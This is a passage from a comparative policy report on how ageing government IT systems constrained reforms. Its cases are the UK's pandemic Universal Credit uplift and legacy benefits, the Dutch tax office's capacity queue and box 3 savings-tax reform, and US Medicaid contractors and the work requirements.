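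Feasibility was therefore a factor, but the judges did not have to decide whether the older systems could have paid the £20, because the policy aim was enough to make the difference in treatment lawful.

The aim was open to criticism. Meers (2022), in *'Legacy benefits' and the Universal Credit uplift*, pointed out that the basic allowances in the old and new benefits are both meant to cover minimal living costs, not to replace lost wages. Many people on the older benefits worked part-time and also lost hours, and those newly out of work were, if anything, more likely to have savings. Meers had given evidence in the case, so he was not a neutral observer. *Court of Appeal Dismisses Legacy Benefits Claim*, by the claimants' solicitors, Osbornes Law, adds that the government did not contest expert evidence that new claimants were in no greater need than existing ones. Simler found this evidence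 compelling in itself but irrelevant, because the government's main aim had not been to relieve poverty.

### Cause or justification?

Parker said that the government would have opposed a rise in the older benefits even if every technical problem had been solved. But documents from March 2020 suggest that the technical problems were not just an excuse. On 3 March officials were already asking how quickly they could temporarily change the rates of both Universal Credit and the older benefits, and on 17 March the Treasury and the ministry discussed whether the older benefits could match the £20 increase. Ministers gave the technical explanation to Parliament in June 2020, a year before Parker's statement, so it was not invented for the trial.

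The policy aim also does not explain who got the money. Ministers wanted to help people who had just lost income, but the government estimated that about 2.5 million households already on Universal Credit benefited straight away. Someone who had been too ill to work since 2017 had not lost a job in the pandemic, but still received the £20 if they were on Universal Credit, because it could not exclude them. Someone in the same position on Employment and Support Allowance did not receive it, because that benefit's software could not add the payment.

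It is unclear how hard ministers tried to extend the increase to people on the older benefits. Paying two million more people £20 a week would have added about £2 billion a year to the £6 billion that the increase already cost, so the government had little reason to press its engineers on whether the older system could be changed.

The ministry's standard reply was that anyone on an older benefit could switch to Universal Credit. Until 27 January 2021 this was untrue for some of the people in greatest need, because nobody could claim Universal Credit if they qualified for the severe disability premium, an extra payment for certain disabled people who live alone. One of the four claimants received that premium. People who were free to switch usually waited about five weeks for their first full payment or took an advance that they had to repay. The ministry would not advise them whether they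 would be better off.

Software explains less about the second year. The older systems could have paid a higher rate from April 2021, but the software required ministers to decide on it the previous autumn. Ministers knew this, yet the rates the ministry announced on 25 November 2020 included only a routine rise. The next day, MPs debated a motion to increase the older benefits in line with Universal Credit, as Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) records. Sunak wanted to wait until spring to see how the pandemic developed. Universal Credit could still be changed then, but it would be too late for the older benefits. In January 2021 ministers considered a permanent £20 increase for both, but the older benefits would have had to wait until 2022–23.

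Parker gave another reason for not raising the older benefits in April 2021. The government wanted to extend the increase for only six months, but the older systems could not safely remove it in October, so a rise would have had to last the full year. For recipients, this was an advantage of the old software. People on Universal Credit lost their £20 in the autumn because their system made it easy to take away. Couling had favoured making the increase permanent.

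Another comparison suggests that the systems' age alone was not the problem. Working Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that Universal Credit was also replacing, did rise by £20 a week from April 2020. The tax office ran it on a separate system. When the increase ended a year later, recipients got a single payment of £500 instead of an extension. (Meers lists Working Tax Credit among the benefits that were not increased, but Parker and Couling both say it was.) The exception also fits the policy explanation, because ministers thought these workers, too, were likely to lose income.

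On this evidence, the software was probably enough to prevent an ordinary rate rise in the older benefits in spring 2020. It is less certain that ministers would have paid for a rise if the systems had allowed it. By November, whether to raise the rates was largely the ministers' choice.

### The dispute in 2022

The same limit came up again when inflation surged. In May 2022, *Old IT system reportedly blocked extra rise in state benefits* (Say, 2022) summarised a Times story that Sunak had asked about raising Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance. According to the story, officials told him that systems dating from the 1980s could change the payments only at the start of the financial year. A ministry spokesperson did not deny this.

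Topple (2022), in *The DWP just lied about not being able to increase benefits*, rejected outright the claim that benefits could not be increased. The article, in the campaigning news site The Canary, relied on a former IT contractor for the ministry, who called the excuse "horseshit". A single contractor is thin evidence against an account that Parker had given a court under a statement of truth the year before. But Parker had also said that a mid-year change was untested, so the contractor may have been right that somebody could have made it work.

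The argument became less important on 26 May, when Sunak announced a flat £650 for households on means-tested benefits, whether old or new, to be paid in two instalments. The first went out from mid-July, about seven weeks later. The payment was separate from the weekly rates, so it did not depend on the annual cycle.

A similar payment might have been possible in 2020, although the ministry was then dealing with an unprecedented number of claims and its system for one-off payments was less tested. Even if the payment had taken the 14 weeks that Couling mentions, money ordered on 20 March would have arrived by the end of June. His estimate was for people on Universal Credit and tax credits, so it may not apply to the older benefits. Parker's account of the rates does not explain why the government could not have paid a lump sum.

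### After the older benefits

The old systems stayed in use past several planned retirement dates. The Institute for Government's history gave 2022 as the completion date for Universal Credit, and by 2021 Parker expected the last transfers in 2024. In October 2025 Couling reported that the ministry had finished moving people from the older income-based benefits. A government that wanted to repeat the £20 increase in 2026 could therefore reach nearly all of these people through one system. Couling sees this as proof that investing in modern IT is worthwhile, though he ran that system for a decade.

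Universal Credit has not replaced every other benefit. People who have paid enough National Insurance contributions can still claim separate "New Style" versions of Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance. The state pension has its own system, which was paying almost £90 billion a year when the ministry moved it to new infrastructure in January 2021.

Re:State, a think tank, argued in a May 2026 report that Britain's remaining legacy systems will stall public sector reform more widely. According to Think Digital Partners' summary, Re:State blames governments for funding software as a project with an end date, then adding new technology on top of neglected core systems. It wants governments to treat software as national infrastructure that needs steady investment.

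The two benefit systems largely support this, since Universal Credit had a permanent team and the older systems had shrinking budgets. The pension computer system is a partial exception, but its timetable is much better suited to a pension that changes every April than to an emergency.

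## The Netherlands: tax reforms that wait for computer capacity

On 1 September 2026 the Dutch state secretary for taxation, a junior minister, told parliament when the tax office's computers would next have room for new policy. Eerenberg (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, gave the end of 2028 for payroll taxes, 2029 for car taxes and 2030 for a group of smaller taxes. He had revised the dates for five parts of the organisation, making all of them later. The Dutch government publishes such limits years ahead and schedules its legislation around them, whereas British ministers learned the limits of their older benefit systems when they wanted to raise payments in a crisis.

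### How a tax law gets its turn

The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, groups its systems into "chains". Some chains handle one major tax, such as VAT, and others do work that many taxes need, such as collecting payments. Managers use a multi-year portfolio to decide which projects in each chain get programmers. Each September, the government sends parliament the annual tax bills and an overview of how much capacity each chain has left.

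A tax bill also goes through an *implementation test*, in which the tax office estimates what the law would require of its systems, its staff and taxpayers, and when it could start. According to a government letter published in June by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), this test comes before the Council of State, the government's main adviser on legislation, gives its advice and before parliament receives the bill. Parliament can still pass a law that the tax office considers unworkable.

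In autumn 2024 an earlier state secretary answered MPs' questions about all this in *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg inzake de Kamerbrief Voortgang ICT Belastingdienst*. Income tax was fully booked. Any new wish that needed a structural change would have to wait until 2029 at the earliest, while parameter changes would remain possible throughout. The answers also gave the split of the 658,000 working days that the tax office had for IT in 2024:

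| Work | Share of IT days | Days (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the data centre and printing | 31% | 204,000 |
| Modernising old systems | 28% | 183,000 |
| Regular maintenance | 15% | 99,000 |
| New legislation | 10% | 66,000 |
| Other improvements, such as better services | 10% | 66,000 |
| Annual adjustments, including parameter changes | 6% | 39,000 |

New laws therefore got about one day in ten. The annual adjustments cover every tax and include the minimum work needed to receive next year's returns, so changing a rate must take very little work by comparison.

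By September 2026 legislation had a larger share than in 2024, when it took 21 per cent of project days, although the categories have changed somewhat. Eerenberg reported that, of the capacity managers could still allocate, about 55 per cent went to modernisation, 40 per cent to legislation and other external obligations, and 5 per cent to strategic improvements. He wants modernisation to take no more than 20 per cent eventually, and he expects 2028 to be the turning point. Even then most chains will have a large backlog of postponed laws and improvements, so a new idea may still have to wait. He also hopes that AI will help the programmers produce more.

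Some American states also limit this capacity by capping the hours their contractors work each year. The Dutch limit is harder to raise because it depends on what the programmers know.

### Why hiring does not shorten the queue

The income tax and payroll tax systems still rely on Cool:Gen, an outdated tool for building software. Fewer and fewer people inside or outside the tax office know how to use it. The tax office spent €218 million on external IT workers in 2023 and had about 1,200 of them in 2024. But the state secretary told MPs that adding capacity would not speed up the replacement of Cool:Gen, because too few people with the right knowledge were available to hire. Programmers with time to spare in another chain couldn't help much either if they had never worked with Cool:Gen.

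The state secretary called the old systems robust and stable, and said the risk lay in shrinking knowledge of them and in the supplier's support. But changing them takes a lot of labour, and large structural changes are impossible. Some applications handle several taxes, so a change to one tax can affect another, much as with Britain's interlocking benefits.

Modernisation makes the problem worse at first and eases it later. While programmers rewrite a chain, the old program still has to process everyone's returns. If a rule changes during the rewrite, they have to program the change into the old system so that it applies this year, and into the replacement so that it still applies later. Adding the insulation supplement to the invented heating allowance during a rewrite would mean programming and testing it twice, the first time in the language being replaced. The tax office can avoid this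 double work by making reforms wait until the rewrite is nearly done, and it does so for its largest rewrite.

If a court finds a tax unlawful, the tax office has to repair it immediately in the old system, using specialists who were supposed to be replacing that system. In 2024 such a repair delayed the modernisation of income tax by 9 to 12 months and other work in the chain by about a year. The tax office then needs Cool:Gen specialists for another year, when there are probably fewer of them, so the next urgent repair is likely to be slower.

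Ministers started this cycle by giving other work priority over modernisation for years, and maintenance fell behind. It was not until March 2023 that a state secretary announced that the government would make room for modernisation. In 2024, seven of the nine projects to remove Cool:Gen were on course to finish in 2026. The completion dates are now 2027 for income tax and 2028 for payroll taxes.

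### VAT has the least room

VAT is probably the least flexible of the major taxes. In autumn 2024 the government could name a year in which income tax would be open to structural changes, but it could not say when the modernisation of VAT would end. The tax office was still choosing a supplier for the software package that would replace its old VAT systems, and it could not draw up a schedule until it had awarded the contract. The government's IT review board had found the tax office's preparations for the purchase inadequate.

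Eerenberg now expects the new system in 2028. Structural changes before then would use scarce labour on programs that the tax office is about to discard. Once the new system is running, such changes will depend partly on what the supplier's package can do.

The Netherlands also cannot freely postpone VAT rules, since many come from the European Union. The tax office has relied on a temporary system, which it calls the "emergency track", for the EU's rules on online sales. It planned to switch to the permanent "main track" in June 2024, but tests shortly before the date revealed so many problems that it kept using the temporary system. According to the 2024 *Verslag*, officials from other member states admitted that they had run into complications too, but were reluctant to describe them.

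### Box 3: the tax on savings and investments

Dutch income tax divides income into three "boxes", and box 3 is for savings and investments. Since 2001 the tax office had taxed an assumed return on these assets rather than the actual one. This was easy to automate, because the program needed only the value of a person's assets.

The assumptions could be far from the truth. One version of the formula, which the government reproduced in the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), treated the first €50,650 of taxable assets as 67 per cent savings and 33 per cent investments. It treated assets between €50,650 and €962,350 as 21 per cent savings and 79 per cent investments, and everything above that as investments. Someone with €150,650 in a bank account and no investments therefore paid tax as if about €95,700 of it were in higher-yielding assets.

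On 24 December 2021 the Supreme Court rejected this. It held that the system violated the principle of equal treatment in combination with the right to property, as the Council of State recalled in its advice on the replacement (Raad van State, 2024). The government repaired the tax, but in June 2024 the court ruled that the repair was not enough, and more rulings followed in August and December. Taxpayers now had the right to show that their actual return was lower than the assumed one. Writing *F* for the assumed return and *R* for the actual one, the taxable return *T* is

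*T* = min(*F*, *R*).

Suppose two people each own €100,000 and the assumed return is 6 per cent. One earns €2,000 and pays tax on all of it. The other earns €10,000 but pays tax on only €6,000. At a rate of 36 per cent, the state collects €2,880 from them, whereas a tax on actual returns would bring in €4,320. Taxing whichever return is lower presumably explains much of the cost of delay, which the tax publisher Nextens put at about €2 billion a year.

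So the government had strong reasons to hurry. On 15 December 2021, nine days before the court's first ruling, the coalition parties had already agreed on a tax on actual returns. Until the court's rulings of June 2024, this tax was due to start in 2027. But the repair work for those rulings would occupy the income tax chain until the summer of 2026, and it delayed the end of Cool:Gen from late 2026 to late 2027. So in September 2024 the state secretary told parliament that the new tax could not fully start in 2027.

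The interim arrangement then became hard to change as well. When MPs debated the law that put the right of rebuttal on the statute book, some of them were worried about property investors whose wealth is hard to turn into cash. The reply was that changing the scheme would endanger the start of the new system, according to the record of the debate in Tweede Kamer's *Wet tegenbewijsregeling box 3* (2025). (The Tweede Kamer is the lower house.)

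### The conditions for 2028

The government then proposed a bill to tax the actual return every year: interest, dividends, rent and "paper" gains, which are increases in value the owner has not yet cashed in. Gains on property and shares in start-ups would be taxed only after a sale.

In its implementation test, *Wet werkelijk rendement box 3* (Belastingdienst, 2025), published on 29 April 2025, the tax office concluded that the new tax could start on 1 January 2028 if several conditions held. Removing Cool:Gen had to remain a priority, because the office might later have too few experts to fix errors, which could endanger the collection of income tax. The Supreme Court must not create much more repair work. The lower house had to pass the bill by 15 March 2026, and parliament must not change it drastically.

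The March deadline arose because banks and insurers, which supply the tax office with much of the data, needed time to adapt their own systems.

By April 2026 the bill was before the Senate, where the tax on paper gains ran into trouble. Meijburg (2026), a tax adviser, described an investor who makes a large paper gain in 2028 and an equal paper loss in 2029. If the amount is €50,000 and the rate 36 per cent, the investor pays €18,000 for 2028, leaving allowances aside, despite gaining nothing over the two years. The bill allowed people to set a loss against later income, but not against the previous year's. Fixing this would be a structural change, since the program would have to reopen an assessment it had already closed.

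The Dutch Senate can only accept or reject a bill, so to meet its objections the government had to send the lower house a second bill that amended the first. The government proposed to tax shares and other financial instruments only when the owner sells them, and to extend this to all assets by 2030. Until then, a small group of assets would remain under the annual tax on paper gains, so the tax office would have to run two methods at once.

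The planned start has moved repeatedly. *Box 3 blijft nog jaren staan* (2026), from the news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives 2025 and 2026 as the earliest dates.

| Position in | Planned start | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2027 | The government had already given up 2025 and 2026 |
| Autumn 2024 | Later than 2027 | Court-ordered repairs delayed the removal of Cool:Gen |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The tax office set conditions for this date |
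| September 2026 | Probably 2029 | A budget deal reopened the bill to meet criticism |
| November 2026 | 2029, with a rebuild in 2030 | The tax office found the amended bill unworkable for 2028 |

### The position in late 2026

In October Eerenberg told MPs that the new tax and a few other changes would take up nearly all the IT capacity that modernisation would free at the tax office over the next two years, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICT Belastingdienst overbelast door box 3 tot 2029* (2026). Other projects might have to wait until 2029.

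The Council of State advised strongly against the amending bill on 2 November. According to its *Advies over de Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (Raad van State, 2026), the temporary mixture of two methods would need 252 staff and cost about €31 million extra to carry out. The Council wanted the government to withdraw both bills and switch to a complete new system in one step in 2030. The old tax, with the right of rebuttal, would stay in force through 2028 and 2029.

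The government went ahead but gave up the 2028 start date. The lower house passed the amending bill on 12 November with the votes of three right-wing opposition parties, whose support probably gives it a majority in the Senate too, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026) reports.

At a Senate hearing on 24 November, Bernard Devilee, who runs the box 3 programme at the tax office, said a 2029 start was realistic if the government solved the problems that tax advisers and banks had raised. His staff would have to build two systems and then convert them in 2030, according to Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026). The banks' representative asked the senators to prevent this, because banks would also have to build systems for 2029 and alter them a year later. The double work comes from the decision to introduce the tax in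 two stages, not from Cool:Gen, and even the most modern software would not remove it. The Senate plans to debate the bill on 14 and 15 December, according to Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026).

### Does the queue protect parliament or restrict it?

The case for the queue is that a law nobody can carry out is worth little. A tax office that loses control of its income tax system puts at risk the money for everything else parliament wants. Dutch MPs also learn about the problem before they vote, from an implementation test that sets out dates, costs and staff numbers. American senators in March 2020 had to rely largely on the Labor Secretary's word.

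The elected chamber also loses some of its power to shape laws. On 9 November 2026 several parties wanted to improve the amending bill, which Eerenberg admitted had "imperfections". He asked them to hold back, saying they could still do something with the rates but not much more, according to Nieuws.nl's *Box 3-wet ingewikkeld* (2026).

Three days later MPs did change the rates, lowering the regular box 3 rate from the proposed 36 per cent to 35.5 and adding a higher rate for returns of more than €60,000 a year (Hart van Nederland, *Meerderheid Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingplan, inclusief miljonairstaks*, 2026). The higher rate was politically the more important of these measures. It is on the border between the two kinds of change, since a program written for a single rate needs a new threshold and a new branch.

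The Dutch lower house normally sits for four years. In autumn 2024, its members heard that structural changes to income tax would have to wait until 2029, so they could not expect any new ones to take effect during their term. A party that wins an election on such a reform may have to campaign on it again before it starts. For a minister, a delay that long is close to a refusal, even if officials present it as a matter of planning.

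But ministers can change the order of the queue. Some single-earner households had fallen below the social minimum, and the highest court for social security cases had ruled on the matter. In 2024 the state secretary decided to keep the start of a tax solution at 2028, ahead of other requested changes, even though programmers would have to build it during the modernisation and might slightly delay the removal of Cool:Gen. The capital gains tax, which the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, badly wanted, then took most of the capacity for 2027 and 2028. Politicians therefore still have a good deal of influence over which changes are made within the yearly limit that the tax office estimates.

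Courts have more power over the queue than MPs do. The box 3 repairs and the help for single-earner households both moved ahead of other work after court rulings. Reforms backed only by a parliamentary majority usually have to wait. This is defensible, since the state has to obey its judges, but it favours people with the means and legal grounds to sue.

The queue has influenced European law. The government told MPs in 2024 that the tax office helps assess EU tax proposals so that Dutch negotiators can press for realistic dates. During talks on a directive about exchanging tax information, member states moved the deadline for some parts to 2030 after a Dutch proposal.

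A weakness of the arrangement is that MPs can hardly check whether a change really needs a year. The officials who make the estimate also have to do the work, so they have a reason to be cautious. The remedy is probably a second opinion from outside experts. Ignoring the estimate would be riskier, given what the tax office has said about the state of its systems.

### Would box 3 have been late anyway?

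There is strong evidence that the software caused the delay from 2027 to 2028. The coalition wanted the reform and waiting was expensive, so the government had little reason to invent an obstacle. The tax office named the problem more than two years before the planned start, and the state secretary showed how each delay led to the next. The court set off the chain of delays, but with modern income tax software the tax office could probably have made the repairs and prepared the new tax at the same time. The repair work of 2024 cannot explain the earlier move from 2025 to 2027, because the start date had already been moved by then.

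Politics explains more of the move from 2028 to 2029. Darroch (2026), in *Cabinet set to postpone asset tax reform again to 2029*, attributed the move to the draft budget deal and to opposition parties' criticism of the bill. Heinen said that the Senate would have voted the original bill down, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heinen* (2026). If he was right, that bill would not have taken effect in 2028 even with better computer systems. Politicians then reopened the design in the autumn of 2026, which left the tax office too little time to build the new version by January 2028. A more flexible system might have allowed them to change the design without losing a year.

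Money was a separate obstacle. Ending the tax on paper gains from 2028 would have cost the treasury €21.8 billion up to 2040, and the government had found only about €4.2 billion to cover it, according to Dagblad010's *Kabinet heeft nog geen vijfde van gemiste inkomsten box 3 gedekt* (2026). The shortfall made the new version harder to defend in parliament, but the lower house still passed it. Building the software would cost far less than the lost revenue. In its 2025 test of the original bill, the tax office estimated a one-off IT cost of €13.9 million and about €112 million a year to operate the tax.

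Most of that annual cost is for staff. Under the old system of assumed investment returns, computers did most of the checking because the tax office already had the figures it needed. Of the 3.9 million people with box 3 income, 2.5 million have only bank and savings accounts, and the office can still fill in most of their tax return for them. The other 1.4 million would have to keep records, and officials would have to check some of their tax returns by hand. The office wanted to examine at least 3 per cent of these more complicated tax returns each year. It would need 877 extra permanent staff and thought it nearly impossible to find them in the first years.

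The Belastingdienst told politicians that they could introduce the tax despite the staff shortage if they accepted poor service and weak supervision for three to five years, but it made the computer work a condition. The start date therefore depended more on the software than on staffing. Better software would still not have made the tax easy to run, because about 200,000 properties have no usable official valuation and someone has to work out what they are worth.

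## United States: Medicaid rules, contractors and the price of a change

The Dutch government schedules tax reforms around the programmers it has. Most American states buy changes to their benefit software from a company, so they have to pay for each reform as well as wait for it. One example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The federal government and the states run it together, and it covers roughly 67 million people. Each state has its own eligibility system, which often also handles food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP).

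Contractors received 82 per cent of Medicaid IT spending in fiscal year 2025, according to MACPAC's *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026), a brief from the commission that advises Congress on the programme. MACPAC puts total Medicaid IT spending at $9.0 billion, about a fifth of the programme's administrative spending, which covered claims processing and other functions as well as eligibility.

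### How a state buys a change

When the law changes, or when officials find that the program gives wrong results, the state writes a change request and the contractor estimates the hours of work. The two sides may negotiate for months over scope and price. The state then ranks the request against the other changes it wants that year, because the contract caps the yearly number of hours or updates. Once the cap is reached, the request waits, or the state amends the contract and pays more.

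Much of what is publicly known about these requests comes from KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, a 2024 investigation of the consulting firm Deloitte, which had contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states. In one case, Beverly Likens of Kentucky lost her Medicaid coverage in June 2023, partly because an error stopped her new application from getting through online. By September the state had submitted a change request. The first phase went live in April 2024 and the second in July. The work took more than 3,500 hours and cost $522,455, or a little under $150 an hour. Likens did not have to wait for it, because a lawyer helped her get her insurance back quickly.

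### More work than hours

In 2023 Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests for Georgia's system would take more than 104,000 hours, or about 3,000 hours each. A team of 50 working full time would need about a year to complete them. The system handles several benefits, and some of the requests had nothing to do with policy, but the estimate still gives a sense of how much labour a state needs to keep its software in line with federal and state rules.

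Two advocacy groups sued Florida in 2023, alleging that its letters ending people's Medicaid coverage did not explain why. The state asked Deloitte how many hours it would take to change the letters, and Deloitte estimated roughly 28,000. Florida sets aside 12,600 hours a year for all revisions, so the letters alone would have used up more than two years' worth. Deloitte later offered a narrower version at 12,000 hours, which would still have taken 95 per cent of a year's hours, although rewriting the letters looked like one of the smaller steps in the invented heating allowance.

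In Texas the waiting list for changes is years long, so staff use workarounds. State records listed 45 active ones in 2023. Many were supposed to be temporary, but one had been in use for nearly 14 years, possibly because a workaround makes the code less urgent to fix. Deloitte's contract with the state describes workarounds as a "real need" because they keep operations going without affecting benefits, but it also makes reducing their number a priority. A state spokesperson said that more complicated workarounds can make applications take longer to process.

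Deloitte disputes that it is the bottleneck. Kenneth Smith, who leads its work for state human services agencies, said that the states own these systems and decide how they operate, that some changes take a day and others a month, and that Deloitte is often "not necessarily the constraint". He said he knew of no client that had been unable to get something it needed done. He may be right about many of the delays, since a state can take months to approve a request or give it low priority for years. The hours are harder to attribute to the states, because Deloitte estimates them itself. One of its managing directors acknowledged under cross-examination in the Florida case that extra hours mean more revenue.

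### Defect or change?

Deloitte says it does not bill extra hours to fix defects, meaning cases where the software does not do what the contractor promised. The state pays for anything new it wants. The two sides do not always agree on whether a change fixes a defect or adds something new.

Florida used to give mothers two months of Medicaid after a birth. A 2021 state law extended this to 12 months, according to KFF Health News' *Florida's Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid*, and federal regulators approved the change in 2022. A state employee testified that in April 2023 officials discovered the system had gone back to two months, even though the change appeared to require only replacing one number with another. Deloitte's witness first said there had been no such problem, then said that it was not a defect, though the company had fixed it free of charge.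 He added that a separate defect might have caused some mothers to lose coverage, because the system was not loading historical data needed to apply the rule. He did not know how many cases this affected. The reform therefore failed some of the mothers it was meant to help, although nobody had intended to block it.

A Deloitte spokesperson said that states do not submit change requests to fix faults. Kentucky did submit one after Likens lost her coverage, although the state called the problem a "limitation of the system" and not a technical issue. In April 2022, Georgia officials identified a defect in how the state recovered overpaid food and cash assistance. Among other problems, the state took some families' entire benefit, and the defect may have affected more than 25,000 cases. A fix went live in February 2024, but the state still needed a formal change request to correct the existing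 cases in bulk.

Jamie Perkins, who worked to make Colorado's Medicaid letters easier to understand, left the job in 2021, frustrated that many of her changes were still not in the system. She called the arrangement a "perverse reward system" because the state was paying Deloitte to fix problems Deloitte had caused. Colorado says its contract now covers such cases and that it had rewritten most of the letters by mid-2024.

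### What the federal money encourages

The federal government pays 90 per cent of what a state spends on developing a Medicaid system and 75 per cent of what it spends on running one. It pays 50 per cent for systems without federal approval for these rates. Kentucky's share of the cost of its change was about $52,000 if the change counted as development, or about $131,000 if it counted as operation.

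Federal matching rates make reform cheaper for states but weaken their reasons to bargain. A state that talks a contractor down by $1 million on a development job keeps only $100,000 of the saving, and may have to use scarce staff time and political goodwill to get it. The rates also favour new projects over upkeep. A $40 million rebuild costs a state $4 million, while $40 million of maintenance costs it $10 million. Re:State criticised British governments for funding software as a project with an end date, and the American rates push states in a similar direction. It is uncertain how strongly states respond, since rebuilds are also risky and many states have kept their old systems.

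Getting the money adds another delay. States must first submit a funding plan to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. ASTHO's *Sustaining DMI*, a guide for state health officials, tells them to expect questions and requests for revisions. Once a system has run for at least six months, a state can apply for certification, which it needs for the 75 per cent rate. This process will deter all but determined states from making small improvements.

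States that receive federal money can do the work in-house instead of using contractors. Their dependence on contractors seems to come more from a lack of expertise. Matt Salo, a former head of the state Medicaid directors' association, told KFF Health News that the companies are "running circles around the state capacity". In Michigan, the state auditor found in 2010 that Deloitte had not passed on its knowledge and skills, so the state could not maintain its eligibility system independently. The auditor said this had added $50 million to Deloitte's original contract of roughly $70 million. According to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, the state now says it is fully capable of running the system itself. Its latest contract with Deloitte is worth $197.4 million and lasts until 2030.

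Tennessee's spending limit for changes grew much faster. In 2019 its contract allowed Deloitte up to $103.6 million for changes outside the original scope, and a 2023 amendment raised the limit to $417 million. The state said that it does not pay to fix the vendor's errors, and that the increase was for modernisation and new federal requirements related to the pandemic. The state may never spend the full amount, but when the limit for later changes can quadruple, the winning bid is a poor guide to the total cost.

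Competition might lower prices, but MACPAC warns that states often require previous Medicaid experience, which can limit the number of bidders, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026). In October 2026 three Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden, who had negotiated the $600 supplement, proposed that contractors fix faults at no extra cost and pay penalties when system failures wrongly end people's coverage. They also want the contracts made public. None of the companies they questioned had supplied the contracts they requested.

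States pay separately for most changes, even when their systems have a common origin. Deloitte built Tennessee's system on components from Georgia's, and Wisconsin's system, in use statewide since 1994, was originally transferred from Florida. Smith says the systems are so customised that a change in one state's system is probably irrelevant to another's. When Congress changes Medicaid, contractors therefore have to program the same reform dozens of times.

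### The work requirements as a test

In July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which set the first national work requirement for some adults on Medicaid. From 1 January 2027, these adults must show that they work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, unless they are exempt. The rule applies in more than 40 states, mostly to people who gained coverage when those states expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects 18.5 million people to be subject to the requirement and 5.3 million to become uninsured because of it by 2034.

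This is a structural change for the software, because eligibility systems that look mainly at income and household now need information on working hours, volunteering, study and illness. The law also requires states to check these adults' eligibility twice a year instead of once. This doubles the number of reviews that staff and computers must complete, even though it sounds like a parameter change.

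KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* obtained contractors' estimates for five states, which together came to at least $45.6 million:

| State | Contractor | Estimate | What it covers | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | $20.3 million | Work requirements and other Medicaid provisions | 32,000 could lose coverage |
| Illinois | Deloitte | At least $12 million | Mostly the new law, with some other work | Up to 360,000 could lose coverage |
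| Wisconsin | Deloitte | Nearly $6 million, plus $4.2 million | Medicaid work requirements, plus food aid changes | 63,000 could lose Medicaid |
| Vermont | Optum | $1.8 million | Work requirements, twice-yearly checks, limits for immigrants | Nearly 55,000 subject to the work rule |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million | First changes only, including food aid | No estimate |

Iowa's figure is the most striking because an earlier estimate was much lower. Before the federal law passed, Iowa legislators wanted their own work requirement, and in March 2025 Accenture estimated that the software would cost up to $7 million. By July the estimate was $20.3 million. The later figure includes other parts of the federal law, so the price of the same work did not triple, but the estimated cost of complying nearly did once Congress, rather than Iowa, set the requirements.

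These costs are small compared with the expected savings. Iowa officials expect to save $183 million in one year if 32,000 people lose coverage, which would pay for the software in less than six weeks. Wisconsin projects savings of $532.6 million a year, so the Medicaid changes would pay for themselves in about four days. A legislature that wanted these savings would not give them up because of the cost of programming.

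Money could also speed up changes. Kentucky approved its first changes on an "emergency" basis days after the law was signed, and some of the food aid changes took effect almost immediately, whereas Likens's fix had taken ten months. But in Vermont, an official said the law had forced the state "to essentially drop everything else we were doing". A high-priority reform can therefore delay other changes, and contractors' estimates do not include those delays.

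In January 2026 CMS announced that contractors, including Deloitte, Accenture and Optum, had promised discounts through 2028. Optum's discount applied to a separate product for work requirements, so Vermont could not use it without moving to a new system that it did not otherwise need. CMS would not discuss the discounts, and Deloitte would not say which states had received one.

AI might lower the price, since much of the work is writing and testing code. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) suggests that AI could help with the rollout as a whole, provided that states are careful. There is little public evidence on whether contractors are using AI for the reprogramming. KFF Health News' account of their estimates does not mention it, though they could easily be using it without disclosing it. Even if they are, the savings may not reach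 the states. Illinois is paying Deloitte a fixed $2 million fee for part of the work, and under a fixed fee the contractor keeps whatever it saves on labour.

### The rule that arrived in June

The law exempts people who are "medically frail", including those with disabling mental disorders or serious medical conditions. States had been preparing lists of qualifying diagnoses. A program can check such a list against the standard codes doctors use for billing, but it needs claims data that the eligibility system often cannot access because the two systems are not connected.

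On 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline, CMS issued an interim rule under which a diagnosis alone would not exempt someone from the work requirement. States would also have to assess whether the condition was severe enough to stop the person from meeting the requirement, which no billing code records. From 2028, the rule also limits people's ability to simply declare that they are frail, which more than two dozen states had planned to allow. Daniel Meuse, who advises states at Princeton University, said states would "have to undo work that they did", according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*.

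Nebraska was the most exposed to the new rule because it had started on 1 May, eight months early, while states that had done nothing by June had less to undo. It had already published a list of qualifying conditions nearly 300 pages long, and it did not ask people to prove how ill they were. Under the new rule, it would have had to work out which of the people it had already exempted were too sick to work.

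Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 29 October Richard Stearns, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the severity test. To do so, he had to find that the states would suffer harm that money could not put right. JC Post's *Judge blocks Trump admin. Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) reports that he found it in the "costly and intensive alterations to their eligibility verification systems". The difficulty of changing software thus became part of the legal case for suspending a new rule. If other courts accept this reasoning, an agency will find it harder to change a rule once the states have built systems to apply it, even when the federal government pays most of the bill.

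Stearns upheld two other parts of the rule, including one that requires states to reject proof of frailty if the diagnosis is more than a year old. That left states to program some of the June rule and ignore the rest, while the final outcome of the case could be months away.

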